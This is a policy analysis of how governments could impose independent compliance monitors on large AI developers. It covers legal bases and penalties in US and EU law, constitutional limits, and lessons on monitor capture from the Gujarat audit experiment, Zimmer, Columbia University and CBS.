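| Basis | Who could impose the monitor | What a breach would cost | What a court could review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition of an export license | The Bureau of Industry and Security | The license, civil fines, and prosecution if the breach is willful | Very little |
| Settlement after a violation | The agency or prosecutors, with the company's consent | Whatever the settlement sets | Little, because the company has usually agreed not to contest it |
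| Contract or voluntary accord | Whoever signs it | Damages or lost business under a contract; no legal penalty under an accord | Contract disputes only |
| Statute | Congress, or an agency that Congress empowers | Fines, court orders or suspension | Normally whether the agency acted lawfully and reasonably |

The bureau regularly attaches conditions to export licenses. On June 30 it could have kept the license requirement and granted Anthropic a license on the condition that the company give a monitor access to its records. Breaking such a condition would violate the export rules. Under the Export Control Reform Act, the maximum civil penalty for each violation is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If the bureau treated service to each of 10,000 foreign customers as a separate violation, the maximum would be at least $3 billion.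 A willful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

A license is still an awkward basis for a duty to detect misuse, because it governs exports. An American in Ohio who uses Fable 5 to write ransomware exports nothing. The bureau could let Anthropic serve foreign customers only if it monitors all its customers, but most of that monitoring might then cover people outside the bureau's authority.

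A developer would also find a license condition hard to challenge. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a company can usually ask a court to set aside an agency's decision as arbitrary, for instance because the agency ignored important evidence. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from that kind of review. A company can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington allowed a claim that the department had exceeded its powers but required a clear violation of the statute. Esquel, a Chinese textile company that the department had linked to forced labor, failed to get an injunction.

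Legion LegalTech made this kind of argument when it said that cloud access to Fable 5 was not an export. The bureau's old advisory opinions support Legion, but a judge who found the law unclear would probably side with the government. The exemption also means that if the bureau revoked a license because of a monitor's careless report, the developer could not ask a court to decide whether the evidence was good enough.

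A settlement is easier to enforce, because the company has agreed to the terms and the authority can suspend a penalty that falls due if the company breaks them, as the bureau did with ZTE. But a settlement requires a violation, and Anthropic apparently had none to settle, because it switched both models off on the night the order arrived. A government that could impose monitors only by settlement would also have a reason to look for violations at companies it wanted to monitor.

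The White House accord carries no legal penalty, but a company that ignored it might still lose government favor. In its discussion of the June executive order, Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argued that leading developers join voluntary arrangements partly because they gain privileged status and a say in the rules. The government can withdraw these benefits without giving reasons, so even a company that kept its promises could lose them if it annoyed the president.

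A contract would be more predictable. An agency that buys access to a model could make a monitor's access a term of the purchase and set a fixed payment for each breach, though courts won't enforce a payment far out of proportion to the likely harm. But the government would have no such contract with a developer that didn't sell to it, and the Pentagon was already trying to stop using Anthropic's products.

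Only a statute could put a monitor in every large developer without a prior violation or the company's consent.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. It would have required twice-yearly audits of leading developers and frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats opposed it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

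The proposal was still a discussion draft on July 9, when the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described it. Two weeks later, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from the draft. As of early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action beyond the bill's referral to two House committees. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

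The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create something very close to a compliance monitor. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department. This verifier would get unredacted records and access to staff and systems. It would report to the department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its corrections, and the verifier would have seven more days to judge whether they were adequate.

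A developer that refused access or failed to respond could face a fine of up to $1 million for each day of each violation. The bill sets no direct fine for rejecting the verifier's recommendations, and a developer would meet the duty to respond by truthfully stating that it will take no action. The department would have to specify in later regulations when corrections are compulsory.

The bill also covers only part of what a misuse-detection duty would, because it addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. A verifier would examine whether the developer could stop someone from using its model to build a cyber weapon capable of that much harm. The definition would exclude ordinary ransomware and a new jailbreak that nobody had yet used to cause harm.

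The Commerce Secretary could restrict or suspend a model that presents an "imminent" catastrophic risk. The order could be limited to certain users, purposes or channels, and would have to state the conditions for ending it. Officials gave Anthropic inconsistent answers on that point in June. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the developer could ask the department for a hearing. A final order would last 90 days and be renewable. Violating either order could carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day for each violation, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

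Until a final order was issued, courts could hear only some constitutional claims against a provisional order. The whole Fable 5 dispute would have fitted between the two orders. Once the order was final, a federal court in Washington could set it aside as arbitrary, which is more review than the Export Control Reform Act allows.

To keep the government from avoiding these limits, the bill would make an emergency order the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But the department justified the June 12 letter by a different risk, that military-intelligence users would obtain the models. It could give the same reason again and argue that the limits don't apply.

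### Other bills in Congress

Democratic Senators Mark Warner and Brian Schatz introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, a mandatory-review bill, on September 24. Mills (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that the bill would create a permanent safety board in the Commerce Department and impose fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. On September 29, Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Republican Ted Cruz objected, which blocked the bill without a vote. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* that Warner promised to keep trying.

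Senators from both parties had also been negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Those talks had stalled by the day Cruz objected (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Two earlier bills set minimum fines instead of maximums. Warner's July bill would make developers give the National Security Agency a model's weights 21 days before release or face fines of at least $100,000 a day (PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026)). A 2025 bill from Republican Josh Hawley would set up mandatory testing by the Energy Department, with fines of at least $1 million a day (Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025)). Both bills focus on the period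 before release, although misuse by customers begins afterward.

### California and New York

Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The final law requires no outside audit. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after the industry lobbied them.

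New York's RAISE Act applies to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must register by January 1, 2027, publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. The fine is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A company at the revenue threshold takes in $1 million in about 18 hours, and one with $50 billion in annual revenue does so in about 11 minutes, so the larger company would probably care more about the publicity than the fine.

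AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends laws of this type, arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed rules and that transparency at least holds developers to their own commitments. If a developer wrote a promise like Anthropic's into its California framework as a duty to detect misuse, the state could fine it for ignoring that duty. But the framework only has to cover catastrophic risks, and the developer can rewrite it. The state would also have to learn of a breach from an incident report or a whistleblower, because no monitor would be checking.

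The FRONTIER Act would indefinitely bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in these areas. Courts might have to decide whether the obligations in a law that California already enforces count as "new."

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Developers of the most capable models, which the act calls models with systemic risk, must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Mills reported that the Commission sent its first information requests to more than 30 companies on September 1.

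Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model if the company's documents don't settle whether the company is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. These experts have more authority than METR has at Anthropic, because a developer that refuses them access risks a fine. But the article only provides for particular evaluations, not for a monitor who stays for years.

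Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to comply or reduce a risk, and if necessary to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding by formal decision. Lutnick had no equivalent power on June 30. With one, he could have made Anthropic's promises binding, but the word "proactively" would still have needed a definition.

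The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine after it is imposed. For a company with turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. A fine that size would matter to the company but leave the model available to its customers.

### A graduated scale of responses

A regulator whose only penalty is a shutdown will often hesitate to use it. Shutting down a popular model hurts customers who did nothing wrong. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, pointed out that universities, health systems and banks now depend on such models and can lose them without warning. The government may be a customer too. The developer knows this, so it can expect small breaches to go unpunished.

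A smaller penalty can deter a developer more than a larger one if the developer thinks the regulator is more likely to impose it. Suppose a shutdown would cost the developer $500 million, but it sees only a 1% chance that the regulator would order one over a late report. The expected cost of reporting late is then $5 million. With a $10 million fine that the regulator would impose 80% of the time, the expected cost is $8 million.

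For the specimen misuse-detection duty, the responses could look like this:

| Response | Example of a breach | What the authority does |
|---|---|---|
| Correction plan | The system catches too few planted cases in one class of misuse | Gives the developer 30 days to fix it, after which the monitor tests again |
| Fine | The developer misses that deadline, or reports a serious jailbreak a week late | Charges a daily amount that rises until the developer complies |
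| Limits on features or users | The failure continues, or nobody is watching one sales channel | Closes the channel, switches off the feature or admits only vetted users |
| Suspension | The developer falsifies logs or shuts the monitor out, or can't stop attacks that endanger lives | Takes the model off the market until the monitor confirms a fix |

The first response to a problem should be almost automatic, so that an honest developer has little to fear when a monitor finds one. Fines should depend on revenue, or a rich company may treat them as a business expense. The authority also has to be able to skip steps in an emergency, because thirty days for a correction plan is far too long if criminals are using a jailbreak to attack hospitals.

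American law handles limits on a model's features or users worse than it handles other responses. On June 26, the Commerce Department restricted a model to listed organisations, but it did so by relaxing a total ban. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could impose partial limits only for an imminent catastrophe. If a developer were merely careless for months, the government would have to fine it or ask a judge for an order.

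De Mooy wants every government review to end in one of a fixed set of outcomes, from unconditional release to restriction under a named law, with written reasons and a right of appeal. Penalties would also benefit from a fixed list, written reasons and a right of appeal. Developers could then see what penalty a breach would bring, and outsiders could see whether the government punished one company more harshly than another for the same breach.

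### Constitutional objections

A law that requires permission to release a model may be a prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before it occurs, which American courts rarely allow. In the closest case, a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court held in 1999 that the government could not require Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, to get an export license before publishing the source code of an encryption program. The court withdrew the ruling in order to rehear the case, so it is not binding precedent, and the government then loosened its export rules.

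Bernstein's argument best fits a developer that wants to publish its model's weights. Even then, the government can reply that nobody reads billions of numbers to learn ideas, as programmers do with source code. The argument fits Anthropic less well because it keeps its weights secret and sells a service. A duty to look for customers who are planning crimes doesn't prohibit Anthropic from expressing anything, and the First Amendment doesn't protect helping a particular person commit a crime.

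An order to shut down a model would be harder to defend than an order to switch off one dangerous feature, because a shutdown also stops millions of lawful conversations. Courts haven't settled whether a model's answers are speech. If they decide that they are, the government would have to explain why a narrower measure wouldn't be enough.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film-licensing law partly because it didn't assure a prompt decision by a judge. The FRONTIER Act's delay in court review looks vulnerable to the same objection. The bill preserves claims that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional, but a developer claiming only that a particular order violated its right to free speech might have to wait for the final order before going to court.

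The Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, might also apply to searches by the monitor. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), an internet company's filter flagged one image in a man's email, and the company forwarded the message, as the law required, to a nonprofit that handles reports of child abuse. The nonprofit opened the email and its other attachments. The Tenth Circuit appeals court held that the nonprofit had acted as part of the government, or as its agent, and had carried out a search. The same rule might apply to a monitor that the government requires and that reads customers' conversations to report crimes. Prosecutors could then lose evidence the monitor had found without a warrant.

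The government could answer that customers agreed to the review when they accepted the developer's terms, but courts don't always find that a clause in a long contract gives up a constitutional right. It would be safer for the developer's own analysts to look for criminals and for the monitor only to check how well they did it. If police wanted to know who had written a conversation that the monitor had seen, they could ask a judge for a warrant.

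## Keeping monitors independent of the company and the government

A monitor can lose its independence through capture, in which it gradually comes to serve the company it oversees. The US government can also use a monitor as political leverage, as it did with the ban on ZTE in trade talks with China. A reform that prevents one of these problems can make the other more likely. For example, the FTC's power to remove Facebook's assessor reduces the company's control over the assessor but increases the agency's.

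### How a company captures its monitor

A company can capture its monitor without bribing it. If the company chooses the monitor, it can look for one with a reputation for leniency, and if it pays the monitor, it can dispute the bills of a strict one.

The hope of more work from the company can influence a monitor even if the company can't dismiss it. Suppose a firm earns $3 million from a monitorship, and a friendly report would raise its chance of a $40 million consulting contract from 10% to 20%. The friendly report is worth $4 million in expected fees, more than the monitorship. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites some evidence of this from credit ratings. Two economists compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings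 differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake. An AI developer's monitor might also hope for work from the developer's competitors, so a hiring ban like ZTE's should cover them too.

A monitor also needs the company's staff to explain the company's systems. Even with a legal right to every record, it will learn faster if a friendly engineer tells it which database to open, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the staff. After months in the same offices, some of the monitor's employees will have friends at the company or want jobs there. METR has disclosed social ties of this kind. Psychologists whom Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If so, honest employees and full disclosure won't be enough to keep a monitor impartial.

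Professional rules don't solve the problem either. *The Monitor-"Client" Relationship* (2014), by the law professor Veronica Root Martinez, examines how poorly the usual idea of a client fits a monitor. A lawyer is supposed to take the side of the client who pays, but a monitor who does that has failed at the job.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to prevent capture comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there with high pollution potential must hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. The rules already barred auditors from working at the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. These safeguards had little effect. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the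 most common kind in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors probably reported measurements they had not taken.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants. They randomly selected about half of the plants, which followed new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
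- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants improved. Those plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

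Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution where the new rules applied. So the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. This is encouraging for AI, where a government may have few firms to choose from.

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show whether central payment would work alone. Duflo and colleagues thought the parts depended on one another. Without repeat checks, a plant could still pay an auditor secretly, and plants would keep hiring lenient auditors if auditors weren't randomly assigned, even if someone checked the audits.

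A second firm could also recheck an AI monitor's work. If the monitor planted 3,000 test cases in a quarter, the second firm could take 600 of them and compare the monitor's scores with the developer's logs. Two honest firms would still disagree about whether an analyst was right to clear a conversation more often than two laboratories would disagree about a sulfur dioxide measurement.

Because neither the plants nor the regulator picked the auditors, the design should also limit political leverage. The experiment didn't test this, because it was designed to detect false reports, not officials who wanted something else from the plants.

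### John Ashcroft at Zimmer

Letting the government choose the monitor went wrong in a well-known American case. In September 2007, Zimmer, a maker of artificial hips and knees, signed a deferred prosecution agreement over payments to surgeons who used its products. Christopher Christie, the US Attorney for New Jersey, chose John Ashcroft's consulting firm as the company's monitor. Ashcroft had been Christie's boss as Attorney General until early 2005. Zimmer told investors it expected to pay $28 million to $52 million for 18 months of work, or roughly $1.6 million to $2.9 million a month.

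Zimmer could not realistically bargain over the fee with an office that could prosecute it. Ashcroft defended the arrangement before a House subcommittee in March 2008, and prosecutors dropped the charge a year later when the agreement ended. The monitorship may well have been good value, but outsiders couldn't tell because nobody had publicly compared Ashcroft's fee or qualifications with anyone else's.

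In *The Corporate Monitor: The New Corporate Czar?*, published that same year, Vikramaditya Khanna and Timothy Dickinson asked when a monitor is worth appointing and what duties, including duties to shareholders, should go with such broad powers. At Zimmer, the shareholders bore the cost of a choice they had no say in.

Morford's memorandum, which came out days before Ashcroft testified, required a committee to consider candidates. According to Neil Getnick, the embarrassment that prompted the memorandum also led the department to let companies nominate their monitors.

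### Columbia University's resolution monitor

In March 2025, the Trump administration cancelled about $400 million in federal grants to Columbia University, which it accused of failing to protect Jewish students from harassment. *United States Investigation of Columbia University* (Waugh, 2025) reports that the Department of Health and Human Services did not announce its finding that Columbia had broken civil rights law until May 22. Columbia settled with the government on July 23 without admitting that it had broken the law. It agreed to pay $200 million over three years, plus $21 million for employees' claims, and to accept an independent monitor.

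Columbia University's *Resolution Agreement Frequently Asked Questions* explains why the university didn't sue. The government had also frozen payments on grants it hadn't cancelled, and Columbia believed its accreditation, its students' financial aid and its foreign students' visas were at risk. The university thought it might win in court and still lose billions of dollars.

Columbia and the government choose the monitor jointly. The university sends the monitor regular reports on its compliance, admissions and hiring, with the admissions data anonymized. Anyone can report a concern to the monitor, who won't identify them to Columbia without their consent (Columbia University's *Federal Resolution Agreement* gives the address).

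The Columbia agreement sets limits that would be useful in an AI case. The monitor doesn't oversee courses, academic content or personnel decisions. AAUP (2025), the professors' association, quotes a clause stating that nothing in the agreement gives the government authority to dictate "the content of academic speech". If the government suspects a breach, it must notify Columbia, give the university a chance to fix the problem and go to arbitration before suing or taking other action. Lutnick's letter of June 30 gave Anthropic none of these protections.

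But limiting the monitor to the agreement offers little protection if the agreement itself covers too much. The original complaint was about harassment. The settlement also covers the Middle East curriculum, new faculty posts, diversity programs, admissions data, and single-sex housing and sports facilities for women. Columbia says it had already begun the reforms or that the law already required them, but it had announced many of them on March 21, two weeks after losing the grants.

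The government argues that universities that take public money must obey civil rights law. Education Secretary Linda McMahon called Columbia's reforms "a roadmap for elite universities" that wanted to regain public confidence, according to Fortune (2025). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) presented the monitor as part of "robust oversight". ACTA, a group of university trustees and alumni that welcomed the deal, rightly pointed out that a monitor is less intrusive than the court-supervised decree the government had wanted earlier. But under a decree, the judge would have been independent of the administration.

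FIRE (2025), a free speech group, said the settlement couldn't be separated from the government's disregard for federal law. The law requires an agency to seek voluntary compliance and offer a hearing before it cuts off funds. Haley Van Erem, a former Justice Department lawyer who worked on the investigations, later supported part of this criticism. In Government Accountability Project's *Whistleblower Disclosure Concerning Title VI Enforcement* (2026), she alleges that officials moved towards findings against Columbia before investigators had established the facts. She also says that investigators found no violation at Brown University, but officials still pressed for a settlement. If she is right, officials were using the Brown investigation as leverage. These are one side's allegations, and she doesn't dispute that antisemitism on campus was serious.

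The first monitor, Bart Schwartz of the consultancy Guidepost Solutions, served for about six months. In January 2026, Columbia and the government replaced him with Charles Cooper, a Washington lawyer, for "administrative and logistical reasons", according to Columbia University's *Update on Columbia's Resolution Agreement with the Federal Government* (2026). The Jewish Chronicle reported that the Justice Department approved Columbia's decision to part with Schwartz, which suggests that the university may have wanted the change. The headline in *One Year Later*, from the student newspaper Columbia Spectator, identified Cooper as a lawyer who had defended a state ban on same-sex marriage. A lawyer's past clients are weak evidence of whether he will be fair. The vague explanation is a bigger problem, because outsiders cannot tell whether Schwartz had displeased the university, the government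 or neither.

By the autumn of 2025, Columbia's acting president was saying that "almost 99 percent" of the university's cancelled grants had been restored. But its conflict with Washington continued. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to cut ties with Columbia from the 2026–27 academic year. In March 2026 the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2026) opened its own investigation and mentioned the monitor in its letter. The agreement had left room for more federal action. ZOA, a Zionist group that supported the agreement, noted with approval that the government could still investigate or defund Columbia over later conduct. An AI developer that accepts a monitor to end a dispute should expect further government action too, unless the agreement rules out new penalties for conduct that the monitor already covers.

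### The ombudsman at CBS

In July 2025, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, was deciding whether to approve Skydance's $8 billion merger with Paramount, the owner of CBS. That month, Paramount paid $16 million to settle a private lawsuit in which President Trump had accused CBS of deceptively editing an interview with Kamala Harris. Critics called the settlement a veiled bribe (Fortune, 2025). The FCC approved the merger on July 24 in a 2–1 vote along party lines (TV Technology's *FCC Approves $8 Billion Skydance-Paramount Merger*).

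Skydance promised the FCC that CBS's reporting would be "fair, unbiased, and fact-based". It also promised that, for at least two years, an ombudsman would evaluate complaints of bias and report to the president of the merged company. The two-year minimum and the narrow role limit the arrangement somewhat, but the promise doesn't define bias or give the ombudsman power to correct anything.

The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, argued that Americans no longer trusted the national news media and that it was "time for a change" (CBS News' *FCC approves Paramount-Skydance merger*). *How the Trump FCC justified requiring a “bias monitor” at CBS* traces the ombudsman condition to a footnote about Comcast's purchase of NBCUniversal, which the commission approved in 2011. That precedent is weak because NBC's ombudsman existed to protect journalists from a corporate owner, whereas the one at CBS was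 to hear complaints about the journalists. Public Knowledge's *FCC Formally Approves Paramount Global/Skydance Media Merger* called the new conditions unprecedented. Federal law forbids the FCC to censor broadcasts, so it could hardly have ordered CBS to change the politics of its news, but it could accept a promise from a company that needed its approval.

In September 2025, Paramount appointed Kenneth Weinstein, a former head of the conservative Hudson Institute, as ombudsman of CBS News. He had little background in journalism, had donated to Republicans and would have no public role, according to *CBS News' new ombudsman has background and duties that differ* (Bauder, 2025). Nine months later, he had made no public statement about CBS's coverage (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He had told some employees that he was scheduled to work one day a month, according to a New York Times report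 quoted in Techdirt's *Surprise* (2026).

Weinstein was tested in December 2025, when CBS postponed a *60 Minutes* report on a prison in El Salvador hours before broadcast. Its correspondent, Sharyn Alfonsi, publicly called the decision political. Alfonsi says in *When the Watchdog Doesn't Bark* that Weinstein never contacted her, before or after. She has a grievance, since CBS later didn't renew her contract, but he could easily have called her. Paramount has since announced an editorial board too. Alfonsi objects that Paramount's directors appoint the board's members and that the board reports to the company's compliance chief.

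None of this shows that Weinstein changed CBS's coverage to please the president. He may have advised executives privately, or had almost nothing to do. But CBS ended up with an overseer whom the government had sought for political reasons and the company could safely ignore. A company can therefore capture a monitor even when people fear that the monitor will give the government leverage over it.

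An AI developer awaiting approval is in much the same position as Skydance. In May, before the Fable 5 order, Loesel (2026) warned in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that a government able to block a model's revenue can extract concessions. His example was China, where the government began by registering algorithms and later withheld approval from models that didn't reflect "core socialist values". American courts would make this approach much harder to copy. But a monitor gives officials repeated opportunities to seek concessions, because each report could become a reason to reopen the terms. The dispute in June over the government's motives shows how quickly people would suspect officials of doing this.

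### Comparing the designs

| Design | Capture | Political leverage | Secrecy | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment by a court | Less likely | Less likely | Some filings may become public | Judges may not know the field |
| Appointment by a multi-member body | Less likely | Less likely if no party or official controls a majority | Little effect | Good if members include specialists |
| Random draw from a pool | Much less likely | Much less likely if officials don't control entry | More firms need vetting | Only as good as the weakest firm in the pool |
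| Payment through a levy | Less likely | More likely if officials can cut the budget | Little effect | Better if the pay is competitive |
| Fixed scope | The company can hide problems outside it | Less likely | Fewer records leave the company | Easier to hire for |
| Simultaneous reports to several recipients | The company can't soften the report first | No single office can bury the report | More people could leak it | More readers can spot errors |
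| Published summaries | Leniency is easier to notice | Misuse is easier to notice | Some risk, even with technical details removed | Outside experts can comment |
| Removal only for cause | Less likely | Less likely | Little effect | A poor monitor is harder to replace |
| Appeal | The company may use it to delay | Less likely | More people see the evidence | Specialists can correct mistakes |

Judges could appoint the monitors, since they have little to gain from pleasing either the company or the government. But a judge may not choose a specialist. Judge Kinkeade chose a lawyer with a background in personal injury cases to monitor ZTE's exports. Congress would also have to give judges the job, because a release condition involves no court case. Congress once had a panel of judges appoint independent counsels to investigate senior officials, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in *Morrison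 v. Olson* (1988).

A multi-member body can include people who understand AI, but having several members doesn't guarantee independence. The FCC's commissioners split by party in their vote on Paramount. The authority could name one member and the developers another, and those two could agree on three more.

That body could vet a pool of firms and draw one by lot for each monitorship. With twelve firms in the pool, a firm that went easy on a developer would have only a one-in-twelve chance of drawing the same developer next time. With three firms the chance would be one in three, and the prospect of repeat business would start to influence firms again. The developer and the authority could each object to a firm with a conflict of interest, but they should have to give reasons and let the body decide. Otherwise, either could reject firms without explanation, as Iran has done with nuclear inspectors.

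If a levy on all large developers funded the monitors, no company would pay its own monitor directly. A levy of 0.02% on combined revenue of $100 billion would raise $20 million a year. Congress would have to authorize the levy and should fix the rate for several years. Otherwise, an official who could cut the budget after an unwelcome report would have the same influence over monitors as a company that pays its own.

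Monitors should send their reports simultaneously to the authority, the developer's board and at least one recipient outside the administration, such as the senior members of both parties on a congressional committee. The Commerce Department's testers and its export control bureau both answer to the same Secretary, so sending a report to both adds expertise but little independence. The list of working jailbreaks could go only to the developer and the authority. Published summaries would let people compare monitors. Root Martinez argued in *Public Reporting of Monitorship Outcomes* (2023) for telling the public more about how monitorships turn out.

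Under a removal-for-cause rule, nobody can dismiss the monitor without proving something like dishonesty, serious neglect or an undisclosed conflict of interest. Replacing Schwartz would have required a better explanation under such a rule. The rule might not survive in court if the monitor counts as a federal official, because the Supreme Court has strengthened the president's power to dismiss officials. Using a private firm with a fixed-term contract would probably be safer.

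Columbia's procedure of notice, correction and arbitration is a good template for appeals, with two changes. An AI agreement needs short deadlines, since two or three weeks without a model can cost a developer a great deal, and the developer should have to fix any urgent flaw while it appeals. Either side should be able to appeal if the monitor exceeds its scope. If the authority made its requests to the monitor in writing, as the FTC could have done with Twitter's assessor, the arbitrator would have a record to judge.

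### Finding enough qualified people

All of these designs need people who understand AI systems, cyberattacks and investigations, and who don't depend on a developer for their income. Six companies signed the White House accord. If each had a monitor with six staff, the number METR has at Anthropic, the monitors would need 36 people in total, about as many as METR employs altogether.

Strict conflict rules reduce the supply further. Suppose 200 people have the right skills, but 120 of them work for AI developers and another 30 left one within the past two years. A two-year waiting period would leave 50 candidates for the 36 posts, and some of them might not want the job. A rule that barred anyone with a friend at a developer might leave no candidates.

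Relaxing some of these rules would be better than appointing people who can't follow the work. Former employees of one developer could monitor another after a year if they had sold any shares, but they couldn't then take a job at the monitored company for several years. The levy could pay them part of a salary during that wait.

Not everyone on the team needs to be an AI expert. An experienced bank investigator could check how quickly analysts handled flags and whether account closures took effect, while security researchers wrote the planted test cases. Officials could also lend staff, but UNSCOM's history is a warning against borrowing them from intelligence agencies.

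Good pay and steady work would also help. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the new system than the researchers could use, probably because it paid better. AI specialists can earn much more elsewhere than pollution auditors can, and a firm won't train a team for a 12-month monitorship that may not be renewed. A pool with guaranteed funding for several years would give firms a reason to hire before the next model is restricted.
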